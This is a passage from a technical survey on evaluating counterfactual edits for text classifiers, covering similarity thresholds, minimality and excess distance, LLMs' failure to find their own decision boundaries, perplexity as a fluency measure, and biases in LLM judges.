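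*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines programs that use a cosine threshold to decide whether two texts mean the same. One program raises an alarm if the cosine between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. For example, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a safety instruction left the cosine at 0.96. Changed quantities were among the hardest cases to detect. In two test sets, rewrites with changed quantities scored closer to the original than faithful rewrites did in roughly 84% and 93% of comparisons. This matters for edits such as E2, which changes only a number.

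Frias also compared reversals with faithful restatements of the same sentences, using nine encoder configurations. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. This doesn't prove that encoders ignore reversals, because the reversals also kept more of the original wording. On average, they shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while the restatements shared about 6%.

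When Frias matched reversals and paraphrases for word overlap, the reversal changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders gave a paraphrase a higher cosine than a reversal with similar overlap about 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder in the alarm program stayed close to 50%. The percentages are rough because the test sets had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap. But they suggest that reversing the meaning does affect the cosine in good encoders, and that differences in wording usually affect it more.

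Most counterfactuals keep most of the original words, so their cosines will be high whether or not the meaning has changed. Comparing the cosine of a one-word edit with that of a full rewrite mostly compares how many words they changed. The cosine is more informative only when the edits change similar numbers of words and the encoder has passed a test like Frias's. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that additional training on synthetic examples of negation and hedging significantly improved an encoder's results on negation tests.

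### Semantic similarity as a measure of minimality

A counterfactual is minimal if it changes no more than the label flip requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want counterfactuals to be minimal, and they check this with both edit distance and semantic similarity. The two measures can disagree. On news articles, GPT-4 listed the influential words before editing, while GPT-3.5 edited directly. GPT-4's edits were closer to the originals by average edit distance (0.23 against 0.33) but had a much lower average semantic similarity (0.65 against 0.91).

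GPT-4 also flipped 82% of the predictions, compared with 49% for GPT-3.5, which may explain the disagreement. An edit that succeeds in turning an article about world politics into one about sport should score lower on semantic similarity than one that fails, because it changes the topic, so penalising low similarity for this task penalises successful edits.

Even a perfect measure of meaning would have this problem. It would give E1 nearly the highest possible score, because "film" and "movie" mean the same thing. E3 would score lower because it replaces criticism with praise. If the edit is supposed to change the true label, however, E3 is the better edit, and the change in meaning this requires necessarily lowers its similarity score.

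Text style transfer, which rewrites a text in a different style while keeping its content, faces the same difficulty. Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022) point out in *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer* that fully preserving the content is sometimes impossible when the "style" is positive or negative sentiment. This may be one reason even the best measures agreed less with human ratings on sentiment than on other kinds of rewriting.

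In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make minimal changes that would make a text harder to classify without changing its label. The table compares these edits with GPT-4's direct attempts to change the label.

| Dataset | Intended effect on the label | Edit distance | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | keep | 0.157 | 0.942 |
| Film reviews | change | 0.226 | 0.87 |
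| News topics | keep | 0.352 | 0.855 |
| News topics | change | 0.278 | 0.65 |
| SNLI | keep | 0.277 | 0.841 |
| SNLI | change | 0.152 | 0.88 |

On news topics, the edits meant to change the label altered less text than those meant to keep it but scored much lower on similarity, so the similarity scores evidently reflected the change of topic. On SNLI, the edits meant to change the label also altered less text, but they scored higher on similarity, which fits Frias's finding that wording tends to dominate. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and no human annotators checked whether the labels had changed. Still, it suggests that a similarity of 0.88 can mean quite different things on different tasks, and that no single threshold would work for all of them.

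High semantic similarity doesn't mean that an edit is small either. The paraphrase about wonderful performances would count as close to the original, but if it flipped the prediction, a reader couldn't tell which of its new words was responsible. The number of changed words is a better guide for explanations, because fewer changes leave the reader fewer possible causes to consider. Semantic similarity is more useful for detecting edits that have drifted to a different subject.

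Neither measure can show that an edit is minimal, because neither compares it with the alternatives. E3 changes only three words, but E1 flips the same prediction by changing one. E3 therefore has an excess distance of 2, meaning that it changes two more words than the smallest edit that works.

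## Whether a smaller edit would have sufficed

In many papers, "minimality" means edit distance. Ross and colleagues use the word this way, and so does *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), whose "edit minimality" is a normalised edit distance. Kalyvas and colleagues also measure minimality by closeness to the original, but warn that their scores don't show that an edit is the smallest possible.

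A one-word edit that flips the prediction is always minimal by word count. For any longer edit, evaluators have to check whether a smaller one would also have flipped the prediction.

### Why superfluous changes mislead

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses a loan application to show how an unnecessary edit can mislead. Suppose the closest counterfactual raises a rejected applicant's salary by €5,000 and gives her one fewer loan. A second counterfactual makes the same changes and also changes her gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, so it grants the loan in both cases. But an applicant who sees only the second counterfactual will think her gender was one of the causes of the rejection.

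In Freiesleben's terms, the longer edit shows a sufficient scenario for a different decision but not a necessary one. In the closest edit, by contrast, every change is needed, because undoing any of them would give a text closer to the original, and by definition no closer text flips the prediction. However, the changes are needed only as parts of that edit. E2 flips the prediction by raising the rating, but E1 flips it without changing the rating.

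Freiesleben therefore reserves the word "counterfactual" for the closest input with a different prediction. He accepts that a slightly longer edit can be a relevant explanation, but argues that anyone who settles for such an edit is either ignoring a better explanation or admitting that the distance measure doesn't capture what is relevant.

### Testing every part of an edit

Ross and colleagues describe a stricter notion of minimality, under which an edit is minimal if no part of it produces the target label alone. Let $S$ be the set of changes in an edit, and let $x_T$ be the original text with only the changes in $T$ applied. The edit is then minimal if

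$$f(x_S) = y' \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_T) \neq y' \ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S.$$

E3 makes three changes, so there are six ways to apply some but not all of them. The third row of the table is E2, and the other five probabilities are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Changes kept | Resulting text | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| but → and | The acting is superb and the film is far too long. 4/10 | 0.12 |
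| far → never | The acting is superb but the film is never too long. 4/10 | 0.40 |
| 4/10 → 9/10 | The acting is superb but the film is far too long. 9/10 | 0.60 |
| but → and; far → never | The acting is superb and the film is never too long. 4/10 | 0.55 |
| but → and; 4/10 → 9/10 | The acting is superb and the film is far too long. 9/10 | 0.65 |
| far → never; 4/10 → 9/10 | The acting is superb but the film is never too long. 9/10 | 0.90 |

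Four of the six partial edits flip the prediction, so E3 fails the test. The new rating is enough without the other two changes.

The edit in the fourth row passes the subset test because neither of its changes is enough on its own, yet it is one word longer than E1 and E2. An edit that passes therefore contains no unnecessary changes, but a different edit may be shorter.

An edit with $k$ changes contains $2^k - 2$ smaller edits to test, each keeping some but not all of the changes. There are 6 for three changes, 1,022 for ten and over a million for twenty. MiCE changed roughly 40 words in an average film review, which would give about a trillion. Its search already took a lot of computation, with 180 candidate edits in each round after the first. Ross and colleagues say that this computation kept them from finding strictly minimal edits, and they leave the problem to future work.

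A faster check undoes one change at a time, keeps the shorter edit whenever the prediction stays flipped, and repeats until no single change can be undone without losing the flip. For 40 changes, this takes at most 820 runs of the classifier. It can miss a shorter edit when changes cancel each other out. Suppose an editor turns "The film was dull" into "The film was never not funny", and the classifier handles negation correctly. Undoing any one of the three changes gives "not funny", "never funny" or "never not dull", all of which are negative. But undoing both negations gives "The film was funny", which is positive.

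Both checks work best on local edits. E5 makes 11 changes, so it has 2,046 parts (smaller sets of those changes), and most of them produce nonsense such as "I acting every superb of the film is far too long. 4/10". If the classifier labels that text positive, it is hard to say what this shows about E5.

### Averaging over successful edits

Averaging edit size over successful edits alone can make a weak method look better than it is. Suppose that four of ten reviews need one changed word to flip the prediction and the other six need five. Method A changes two words in every review and flips only the four easy ones. Method B finds the smallest edit for all ten. The average edit is 2 words for method A and 3.4 for method B, although B changes fewer words in every review that A flips.

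On those four reviews alone, the averages are 2 for A and 1 for B, which is the right order. Ross and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on their 76 human-edited film reviews, where the human edits and MiCE's edits all flipped the prediction. The human edits changed 14.9% of the words on average, and MiCE's changed 17.9%. So on at least some of these reviews, MiCE missed a smaller edit that a person had found without trying to flip that classifier.

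Excess distance also corrects the comparison between A and B, because it subtracts the size of the smallest edit each text required. A's average excess is 1 word and B's is 0. But a method that changes exactly one word in every review would also average 0, since it succeeds only where one word is enough. Average excess distance over successful edits therefore means little without the flip rate.

### An experiment with known smallest edits

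To compute excess distance, researchers need to know the smallest edit that flips the model's label. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues could find it because they used small tables of data instead of free text. They wrote every possible row of each table as a short description and asked a language model to classify all of them. They could then look up the closest row that the model had given the other label.

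There were three tasks:

- Income: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, given age and education (1,920 rows).
- House prices: whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 rows).
- Heart disease: whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 rows).

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to revise the values so that its answer would change. They then looked up the answer the model had given for the revised row in a separate conversation.

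They measured distance as the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's range (Gower's distance):

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}.$$

Here $z$ is the original row, $z'$ the revised row and $p$ the number of features. If $z_M$ is the closest row with the other label, the excess distance is

$$\text{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M).$$

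For example, suppose the model prices a house with 5 bedrooms and 4 bathrooms above $1.5 million, and the closest house it prices lower has 3 bedrooms and is otherwise the same. Bedrooms range from 1 to 5 and there are four features, so the distance is (2/4)/4, or 0.125. If the model proposes 1 bedroom and 1 bathroom instead, both features change by their full range and the distance is 0.5. The excess distance is 0.375.

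Mayne and colleagues report three measures. Validity is the flip rate over all rows. Mean excess distance is averaged over valid revisions only. Exact match is the share of all rows for which the model finds a closest row with the other label.

When the prompt asked only for a revision that would change the answer, the models nearly always succeeded but changed far more than necessary. With o3, the answer flipped 100% of the time on all three tasks, and the mean excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. An excess of 0.50 is half the distance between opposite corners of the table. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, which is much like returning E5 for every negative review.

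The researchers also asked the models for the smallest revision that would work and gave them the distance formula. The models then tended to change too little. The averages in the table are calculated from the published results for each of the seven models.

| Task | Prompt | Validity (%) | Mean excess distance | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any revision | 97.14 | 0.13 | 8.5 |
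| Income | smallest revision | 36.30 | 0.02 | 18.1 |
| House prices | any revision | 95.62 | 0.36 | 0.0 |
| House prices | smallest revision | 19.62 | 0.03 | 12.4 |
| Heart disease | any revision | 97.85 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| Heart disease | smallest revision | 27.15 | 0.02 | 14.4 |

Exact match rose from 2.89% to 14.9% over all models and tasks, but the larger DeepSeek model's exact match fell from 19.7% to 4.2% on the income task. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

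The excess distances under the second prompt are low partly because they average only the minority of revisions that worked. Mayne and colleagues explain that a very small change succeeds when the original row is near the decision boundary, so these averages mostly cover the easy rows. They also acknowledge that the measure leaves out failed revisions and can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Exact match is safer here because it counts every row, although it gives no credit for coming close.

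The paper calls this pattern a trade-off between validity and minimality. The trade-off comes from these models rather than the task, since the closest row with the other label is both valid and minimal. A simple program would find that row by querying the model on each row in order of distance.

### Checks on the result

Mayne and colleagues tested several other explanations for the failures. One is that the result depends on Gower's distance. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with two other numerical distances and one based on sentence embeddings. Under every distance, validity was 100% with the first prompt and between 12% and 15% with the second, while excess distance fell. (The paper says that this check used house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance match the income results, so the task may be mislabelled.)

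Rewording the prompts made little difference either. The researchers had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt, and no version led Llama to make revisions that were both valid and minimal. The pattern also held when they raised the temperature to 1.0.

An unstable decision boundary could make the task impossible, because a revision that crosses the boundary in one run might fail to cross it in the next. To test this, the researchers asked Llama the income question in 50 different wordings. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the revisions that originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

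Poor arithmetic explains at most some of the failures. In a separate test, the models had to say which of four houses was closest to a given one. The models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time. The two DeepSeek models were right nearly every time and o3 every time, but all three still failed at the main task.

The remaining possible cause is poor self-prediction. In 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer to the revised description. When they told it to propose at least five candidates and predict its answer to each, validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often wrong. The failure is much better established than its cause, since thirty traces from one model are thin evidence and a written trace may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

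### From tables to free text

Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on realistic inputs, since they already fail with two to four features. That seems likely for finding the smallest edit, but flipping the prediction may well be easier in text. The prediction for a house price depends on a hidden threshold, and a change of 500 square feet will usually fall short of it. A review contains words such as "superb" and "dreadful" that strongly favor one label, so a model can change them and flip the prediction without knowing where the boundary is.

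Later results from Kalyvas and colleagues fit this. The researchers also asked models for minimal edits, but to film reviews and to texts that either support a given statement or don't. With their basic prompt, Llama 3.1 70B flipped its own prediction on 82% of the film reviews and 87% of the other texts. Qwen 2.5 72B did so on 94% of each. These rates are far above Llama 3.3 70B's 10% to 25% on the tables with the second prompt.

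Kalyvas and colleagues don't measure excess distance, so their results don't refute the earlier finding. Llama's edits of film reviews had a normalised distance of 0.12 and Qwen's had 0.22, but nobody knows how much of that was necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to change the words "crucial for classification", while Mayne and colleagues asked for a revision just past the boundary. A model that replaces every word of praise or blame would satisfy the request to change crucial words and still change too much. Undoing the changes one at a time would show how often this happened.

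In free text, an evaluator can usually establish only a lower bound on excess distance. If someone finds a successful edit four words shorter than the one under test, the excess is at least four words. Proving that the excess is zero requires ruling out every shorter edit, and there are usually far too many to try.

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, feed an editor's output back to it for a second edit, which gives a lower bound on how much longer than necessary that edit is. Suppose an editor turns the example review into E3, three words away, and then has to make E3 negative again. The original review is a correct answer three words from E3, so if the editor returns a text five words from E3, the second edit is at least two words too long. Filandrianos and colleagues use such failures to measure what they call an editor's inconsistency.

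A consistent editor can still make unnecessary changes. Suppose an editor always swaps "film" and "movie" in addition to making the changes needed to flip the label. It would make the swap in the first edit and undo it when flipping the label back. Both edits would have the same length, so the test would not detect the unnecessary swap.

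## Fluency: perplexity and its limits

If another classifier gave E4 a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.45, E4 would flip the prediction with a one-word change. It would still be a poor explanation, because a phrase like "far too masterpiece" might show only how the classifier behaves on text it never receives.

Researchers therefore also check whether an edited text reads naturally. Ross and colleagues want fluent edits so that a change in prediction isn't caused by text unlike anything people write. Xu and colleagues also want them because people find poorly phrased explanations less useful. Sometimes only the second reason applies. Social media posts often contain broken grammar, so an ungrammatical edit may be a fair test of a classifier that sorts them, even if readers dislike it.

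Nguyen and colleagues give an example from GBDA, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients (how sensitive its output is to each part of the input) to search for edits. A reviewer calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash". GBDA changes these to "complicated" and "pure the magic", and the prediction flips to positive. Although GBDA's search penalises disfluent text, the edited text is ungrammatical, so it is unclear whether the classifier responded to "magic" as it would in a normal sentence or to the broken grammar.

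### How perplexity works

Most papers estimate fluency with perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model reads the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ from left to right and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but that product shrinks with every extra token. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the $T$-th root, and then inverts the result so that unpredictable text scores higher:

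$$\text{PPL} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \right)^{-1/T} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \right).$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. This is equivalent to having 2.83 equally likely tokens at each position. If an edit lowers one of the 0.25 probabilities to 0.001, the product falls to 1/16,000 and the perplexity rises to 11.25.

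The same slip matters much less in a longer text. Making one token 250 times less probable multiplies the perplexity by $250^{1/T}$:

| Length in tokens | Rise in perplexity from one such slip |
|---|---|
| 4 | 298% |
| 12 | 58% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 200 | 3% |

A word like E4's "masterpiece" would therefore raise perplexity noticeably in a 12-token review but very little in a long one. Real increases are somewhat larger, because an odd word usually makes the next few words harder to predict too. Evaluators could avoid most of the dilution by computing perplexity over only the changed words and the few words after them, and comparing it with that of the same stretch of the original.

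### Averages and scoring models

A few extreme texts can dominate the mean perplexity. If four edited texts have perplexities of 40, 50, 60 and 2,000, the mean is 537.5 and the median is 55. McAleese and Keane report the median for this reason. But a method could garble four edits in ten and still have an unremarkable median, so it helps to report both the mean and the median. The two tend to be closer for longer texts. In *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding a detectable signal in generated text, ordinary 200-token outputs had a median perplexity of 4.22 and a mean of 4.48.

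The choice of scoring model matters more. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) edited short biographies by converting each one to a vector, changing the part that encodes gender, and converting the result back to text. The original biographies had an average perplexity of 22.62 under Mistral 7B and 104.67 under GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The three editing methods also ranked differently under the two models. MiMiC+ had the highest perplexity of the three under Mistral (19.14) and the lowest under GPT-2 (48.84), though the differences between methods were small and may be noise.

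Perplexity also depends on how the scoring model splits text into tokens. If two models both give a sentence a probability of $10^{-12}$, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, the perplexities are 10 and 5.6. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) treats perplexities as comparable only "to some degree", even for models that share their vocabulary and training data.

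Similar problems arise when comparing perplexity between languages. *Macro* measures the perplexity of its edits with mGPT, a multilingual model. Before any training, Gemma 3 12B's edits of the same general-topic sentences had a perplexity of 53.9 in English and 14.9 in Swahili. The Swahili edits are unlikely to have been more than three times as fluent. mGPT may split Swahili words into more pieces, each easy to predict from the one before it. Comparisons within one language are safer, and on average *Macro*'s training lowered perplexity by 18.63% relative to the untrained models. Its training score does not reward fluency, and no human raters checked whether the edits read better.

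### Comparing the edit with the original

Dividing the edited text's perplexity by the original's removes some of these differences. A ratio of 1.0 means that the two texts are equally predictable to the scoring model. Xu and colleagues use this ratio for edited search queries and treat 1.0 as ideal, so a text can score worse for being too predictable as well as for being garbled.

However, their significance tests use the plain distance from 1.0, which penalizes a rise more than an equivalent fall. A fourfold rise gives a ratio of 4, which is 3 away from the ideal, while a fourfold fall gives 0.25, which is only 0.75 away. On one set of web queries, a baseline that answers with a whole sentence copied from a document had a ratio of 0.245, and *CFE2*'s edits had a ratio of 1.774. The copied sentences are slightly closer to the ideal by plain distance, but *CFE2* is much closer on a logarithmic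 scale, which weights equivalent rises and falls equally.

The perplexity formula that Xu and colleagues print is also unusual, because it multiplies each token's negative log-probability by its probability and leaves out the exponential. By this formula the four-token text above scores 0.35, and reducing one token's probability to 0.001 lowers the score to 0.26, so a nearly impossible word would count as an improvement. The formula is probably a misprint, since a baseline that only blanks out words had ratios between 3.2 and 5.4, as one would expect from ordinary perplexity.

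MiCE's fluency measure is a ratio too, but it uses a masked language model, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides. For a text of $N$ tokens, Ross and colleagues make $N$ copies and hide a different token in each. They average the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the hidden token) over the copies, then divide the edited text's average by the original's:

$$\frac{L(x')}{L(x)}, \qquad L(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_N).$$

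The target is again 1.0. This takes about 16.5 seconds for an average film review, longer than MiCE takes to produce the edit.

A ratio of losses is smaller than the matching ratio of perplexities, because loss is on a logarithmic scale. If the original's average loss is 2 and the edit's is 2.2, the loss ratio is 1.10. The perplexities are the exponentials of these losses, 7.4 and 9.0, and their ratio is 1.22. A reader who compares MiCE's fluency scores with *CFE2*'s would therefore underestimate how much MiCE's edits changed perplexity.

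MiCE's average ratios were between 0.97 and 0.98 on all three datasets, and Ross and colleagues conclude that the edits made no notable difference to fluency. When they chose the words to replace at random, the edits became larger and the ratios fell to between 0.93 and 0.96. The text became more predictable as MiCE replaced more of it, which may be partly because the editor and the scorer are both versions of T5. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) notes that human writing generally has a higher perplexity than a model's own output when that model scores both, because human writing departs from the patterns the model rates as likely. Human writing that a model has revised falls in between.

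An average near 1.0 can also hide large changes in both directions, so the spread of the ratios matters too. If half the edits have a ratio of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average is still 1.0.

### Whether lower perplexity is better

Papers that report perplexity without a ratio usually treat the lowest value as the best. A control experiment by Avitan and colleagues shows why this is risky. They converted the biographies to vectors and back without changing the vectors, and average perplexity fell from 22.62 to 18.17 under Mistral and from 104.67 to 52.58 under GPT-2. This process can only lose information, so it should not have improved the writing. Avitan and colleagues suggest that it simplified the text.

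In one of their edited biographies, for example, a lawyer was "selected by her peers to be selected by the Florida Super Lawyers". The outputs of all three editing methods had lower average perplexities than the originals, yet human raters found the originals significantly more readable in two of the comparisons.

McAleese and Keane found that methods built on language models can lower perplexity by rewriting more of the text. On short film-review sentences, Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to write counterfactuals, had a median perplexity of 139, against 653 for HotFlip. But Polyjuice's edits were the least similar to the originals and flipped only 35% of predictions. The study also used GPT-2 to compute perplexity, which probably lowered Polyjuice's score. The comparison doesn't give the original sentences' perplexity, so it's unclear whether 139 is natural for such sentences or a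 sign of unusually bland text.

In the worked example, E5 would probably score well, because "I loved every minute of this film" is a stock phrase. E2 might score worse than the original because a rating of 9/10 is surprising after a complaint about length. That surprise comes from the change that makes E2 informative about the classifier, not from any grammatical error.

#### Length, repetition and punctuation

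Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used a large version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be good text. Perplexity varied widely for passages shorter than 25 tokens, mostly between 100 and 1,000. It was lower for longer passages and became fairly stable once they exceeded 100 tokens.

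One reason is that later words have more context. In one of their examples, a sentence about the emperor Nero's popular rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" had 187.9. Together they had 60.6, lower than either alone. These figures imply that the second sentence had a perplexity of about 40 when it followed the first.

Adding context can lower a sentence's perplexity even when the context is nonsense. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words in front of a short Chinese sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. An edit that adds words can therefore seem more fluent than one that deletes them, whatever the quality of the writing.

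Wang, Deng and colleagues also repeated the ends of their passages, which should make them worse:

| Change to the passage | Average perplexity | Share of passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| none | 412 | |
| last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| last 10 tokens repeated once | 36 | 2% |
| last 10 tokens repeated three times | 14 | 0% |

With longer repetitions, perplexity fell for nearly every passage, because once a phrase has started to repeat, the model can easily predict the rest of it. In the second row, perplexity rose for 70% of the passages, as it should, but the average fell because a few passages had extremely high scores to begin with. This is another argument for reporting the median. Wang, Deng and colleagues nevertheless present the row as further evidence that repetition lowers perplexity.

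Punctuation has a surprisingly large effect. Removing only the last punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280 (the passages differ slightly from those in the table). A generator that drops the final full stop will therefore look less fluent for a reason few readers would care about.

#### Subject and style

Perplexity also depends on what a text is about. HotFlip's median perplexity was 653 on film-review sentences but 132 on pairs of questions and sentences from another dataset. The reviews were short fragments and the pairs were longer, so length and style may both have contributed to the difference. The numbers therefore don't show that HotFlip writes better about one subject than the other.

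Unusual content can raise perplexity even in good writing. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) compared the perplexity of 8,005 conference papers with their reviewers' ratings. Papers with higher perplexity received slightly higher ratings on average, and award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the rest, which goes against the assumption that lower perplexity is better. However, the correlation with ratings was as low as 0.03 for some scoring models, so perplexity is almost no help in judging a single paper.

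Perplexity is most useful for comparing an edit with its original when the two are similar in length. A large rise then suggests a problem near the edit, and a large fall suggests that the generator has replaced the writer's wording with more conventional phrasing. *Look It Up* reports perplexity "only because it is customary" in its field and adds other measures of quality.

### Scoring by a judge model

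A judge model can rate the writing more directly than perplexity does. Nguyen and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) score each edited text from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness (whether the text is logical and well structured) and fluency (whether it reads naturally). A judge model can give a low score to a text with a repeated phrase, even when the repetition improves its perplexity, and a high grammar score to a sentence that is unusual but correct.

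The scores depend on which model is the judge, however. ChatGPT gave film reviews edited by crowd workers an average of 2.92 for grammar, while Mistral 7B gave the same reviews 4.88. Temperature made little difference to either judge's scores. The two judges ranked the editing methods in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 1.0, but their scores for individual texts agreed less, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.7. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare methods but not to decide whether a particular edit is acceptable.

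As a further check on Mistral, Nguyen and colleagues compared its scores for SNLI pairs that agree with its scores for pairs that contradict each other. The pairs that agree scored higher, especially on cohesiveness and fluency, and Nguyen and colleagues count this in Mistral's favor. But it is a problem for evaluating counterfactuals, because an edit meant to turn agreement into contradiction may get a lower fluency score for doing so, even when both sentences are fluent, as in "A man is running" and "The man is asleep."

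#### Preference for machine-written text

ChatGPT also scored edits by the language model Llama 2 above edits by people, and GPT-2 gave the Llama 2 edits lower perplexity. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these models may be biased evaluators. The agreement between ChatGPT and GPT-2 is weak evidence that Llama 2 writes better than people, since both are language models and may score the same kind of text well.

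Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, studied this preference on a larger scale. Nine judge models, with 1 billion to about 12 billion parameters, made over 94,000 choices between a human summary of an article and a machine summary of about the same length. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the judge made it both times. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest model chose the machine summary more often when the two summaries had fewer words and phrases in common.

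When the summaries overlapped heavily, this preference mostly disappeared, but the judges then tended to pick either the first summary or the last. Counterfactuals can raise the same problem, because two small edits of the same review share nearly all their words, and a judge comparing them may choose by position. A judge comparing a small human edit with a full machine rewrite such as E5 may instead favor the rewrite for its style. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) counts a comparison as a tie when the judge's choice changes with the order. This removes inconsistent choices but leaves any consistent preference for machine style.

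Fang and colleagues didn't ask people which summary was better, so the judges may sometimes have been right. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) includes human ratings. They measure whether a summary of computer code covers the right content, not how well it reads. CodeLlama 7B rated its own summaries 1.14 points higher than people did, but the human raters also scored human-written summaries below most of the machine-written ones. Evaluators need human ratings of the same texts to tell how much of a judge's preference is bias.

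#### Labels and formatting

Telling an LLM judge who wrote a text can change its score. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) attached source labels to pairs of responses and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between them. Both models favored responses labeled "expert", followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". A judge that prefers machine-written text when it sees no labels may therefore still prefer text labeled "human" over text labeled "LLM".

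More recent models also respond to labels. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested three current judges, one each from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, on texts whose author labels varied. On a text about chess, Claude gave scores 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model. The share of the bias that stayed the same across documents was 62% for the Gemini judge, 57% for the GPT judge and only 19% for Claude. Measuring the bias on a few texts and subtracting it from the scores of others could therefore easily make those scores less accurate, and it is simpler to hide the author from the judge.

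Formatting can also affect the comparison. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose text with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. The human comparison used only 30 pairs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a chat model asked to edit a plain review may add formatting without being told to, and this formatting is easy to remove before scoring.

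## Whether the correct label should change along with the prediction

E1 does well on every measure discussed so far. It flips the prediction by changing one word, "film" to "movie", keeps the meaning and reads as naturally as the original. But the review still calls the movie far too long and gives it 4/10, so the correct label is still negative and the new prediction is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this makes E1 a bad explanation, and some would not call it a counterfactual.

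### Four outcomes

Suppose there are two labels and the classifier labelled the original correctly. An edit can then change the prediction, the true label, both or neither.

| | True label changes | True label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | The classifier follows a distinction that readers also draw (E3, E5) | The classifier makes an error on the edited text (E1) |
| Prediction stays the same | The classifier misses a real difference | The edit failed, or the classifier was right to stay steady (E4) |

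E2 is missing because its true label is debatable. The new rating is clearly positive, but the sentence before it still ends in a complaint.

E3 and E5 turn a negative review into a positive one, and the prediction changes too. The classifier's predictions therefore match readers' judgments before and after each edit, though not necessarily for the same reasons. E3 removes the complaint and raises the rating, but the new rating alone was enough to flip the prediction.

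An edit that changes neither the prediction nor the correct label can be a failure or a success, depending on its purpose. E4 failed because it was meant to flip the prediction. But if a tester swaps in a synonym to check whether the classifier still gives the same prediction, an unchanged prediction is the right result.

None of the five edits shows the classifier missing a change in the true label, but the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues contains many such cases. Their recurrent network's accuracy was 23.6 percentage points lower on the revised reviews than on the originals. It was therefore right about the original and wrong about the revision in at least 23.6% of the pairs, which means it gave both reviews the same label.

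The flip rate and the true-label change rate aren't enough to fill in the table. Suppose that both are 50% for some set of edits. If the same edits change both labels, the classifier is right about every edited text. If one half of the edits changes only the prediction and the other half changes only the true label, it is wrong about every one. In general, if $F$ is the flip rate, $T$ the true-label change rate and $B$ the share of edits that change both labels, then

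$$\max(0,\; F + T - 1) \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min(F, T).$$

If 90% of edits flip the prediction and 60% change the true label, the share that do both, $B$, could be anywhere from 50% to 60%. To find its actual value, evaluators have to record the predicted and true labels for each edit.

### Misclassified originals and additional labels

If the classifier got the original text wrong, the same changes have the opposite result. This table shows whether its prediction for the edited text is right, again assuming there are only two labels.

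| What the edit changes | Original labelled correctly | Original labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels | right | wrong |
| Only the prediction | wrong | right |
| Only the true label | wrong | right |
| Neither | right | wrong |

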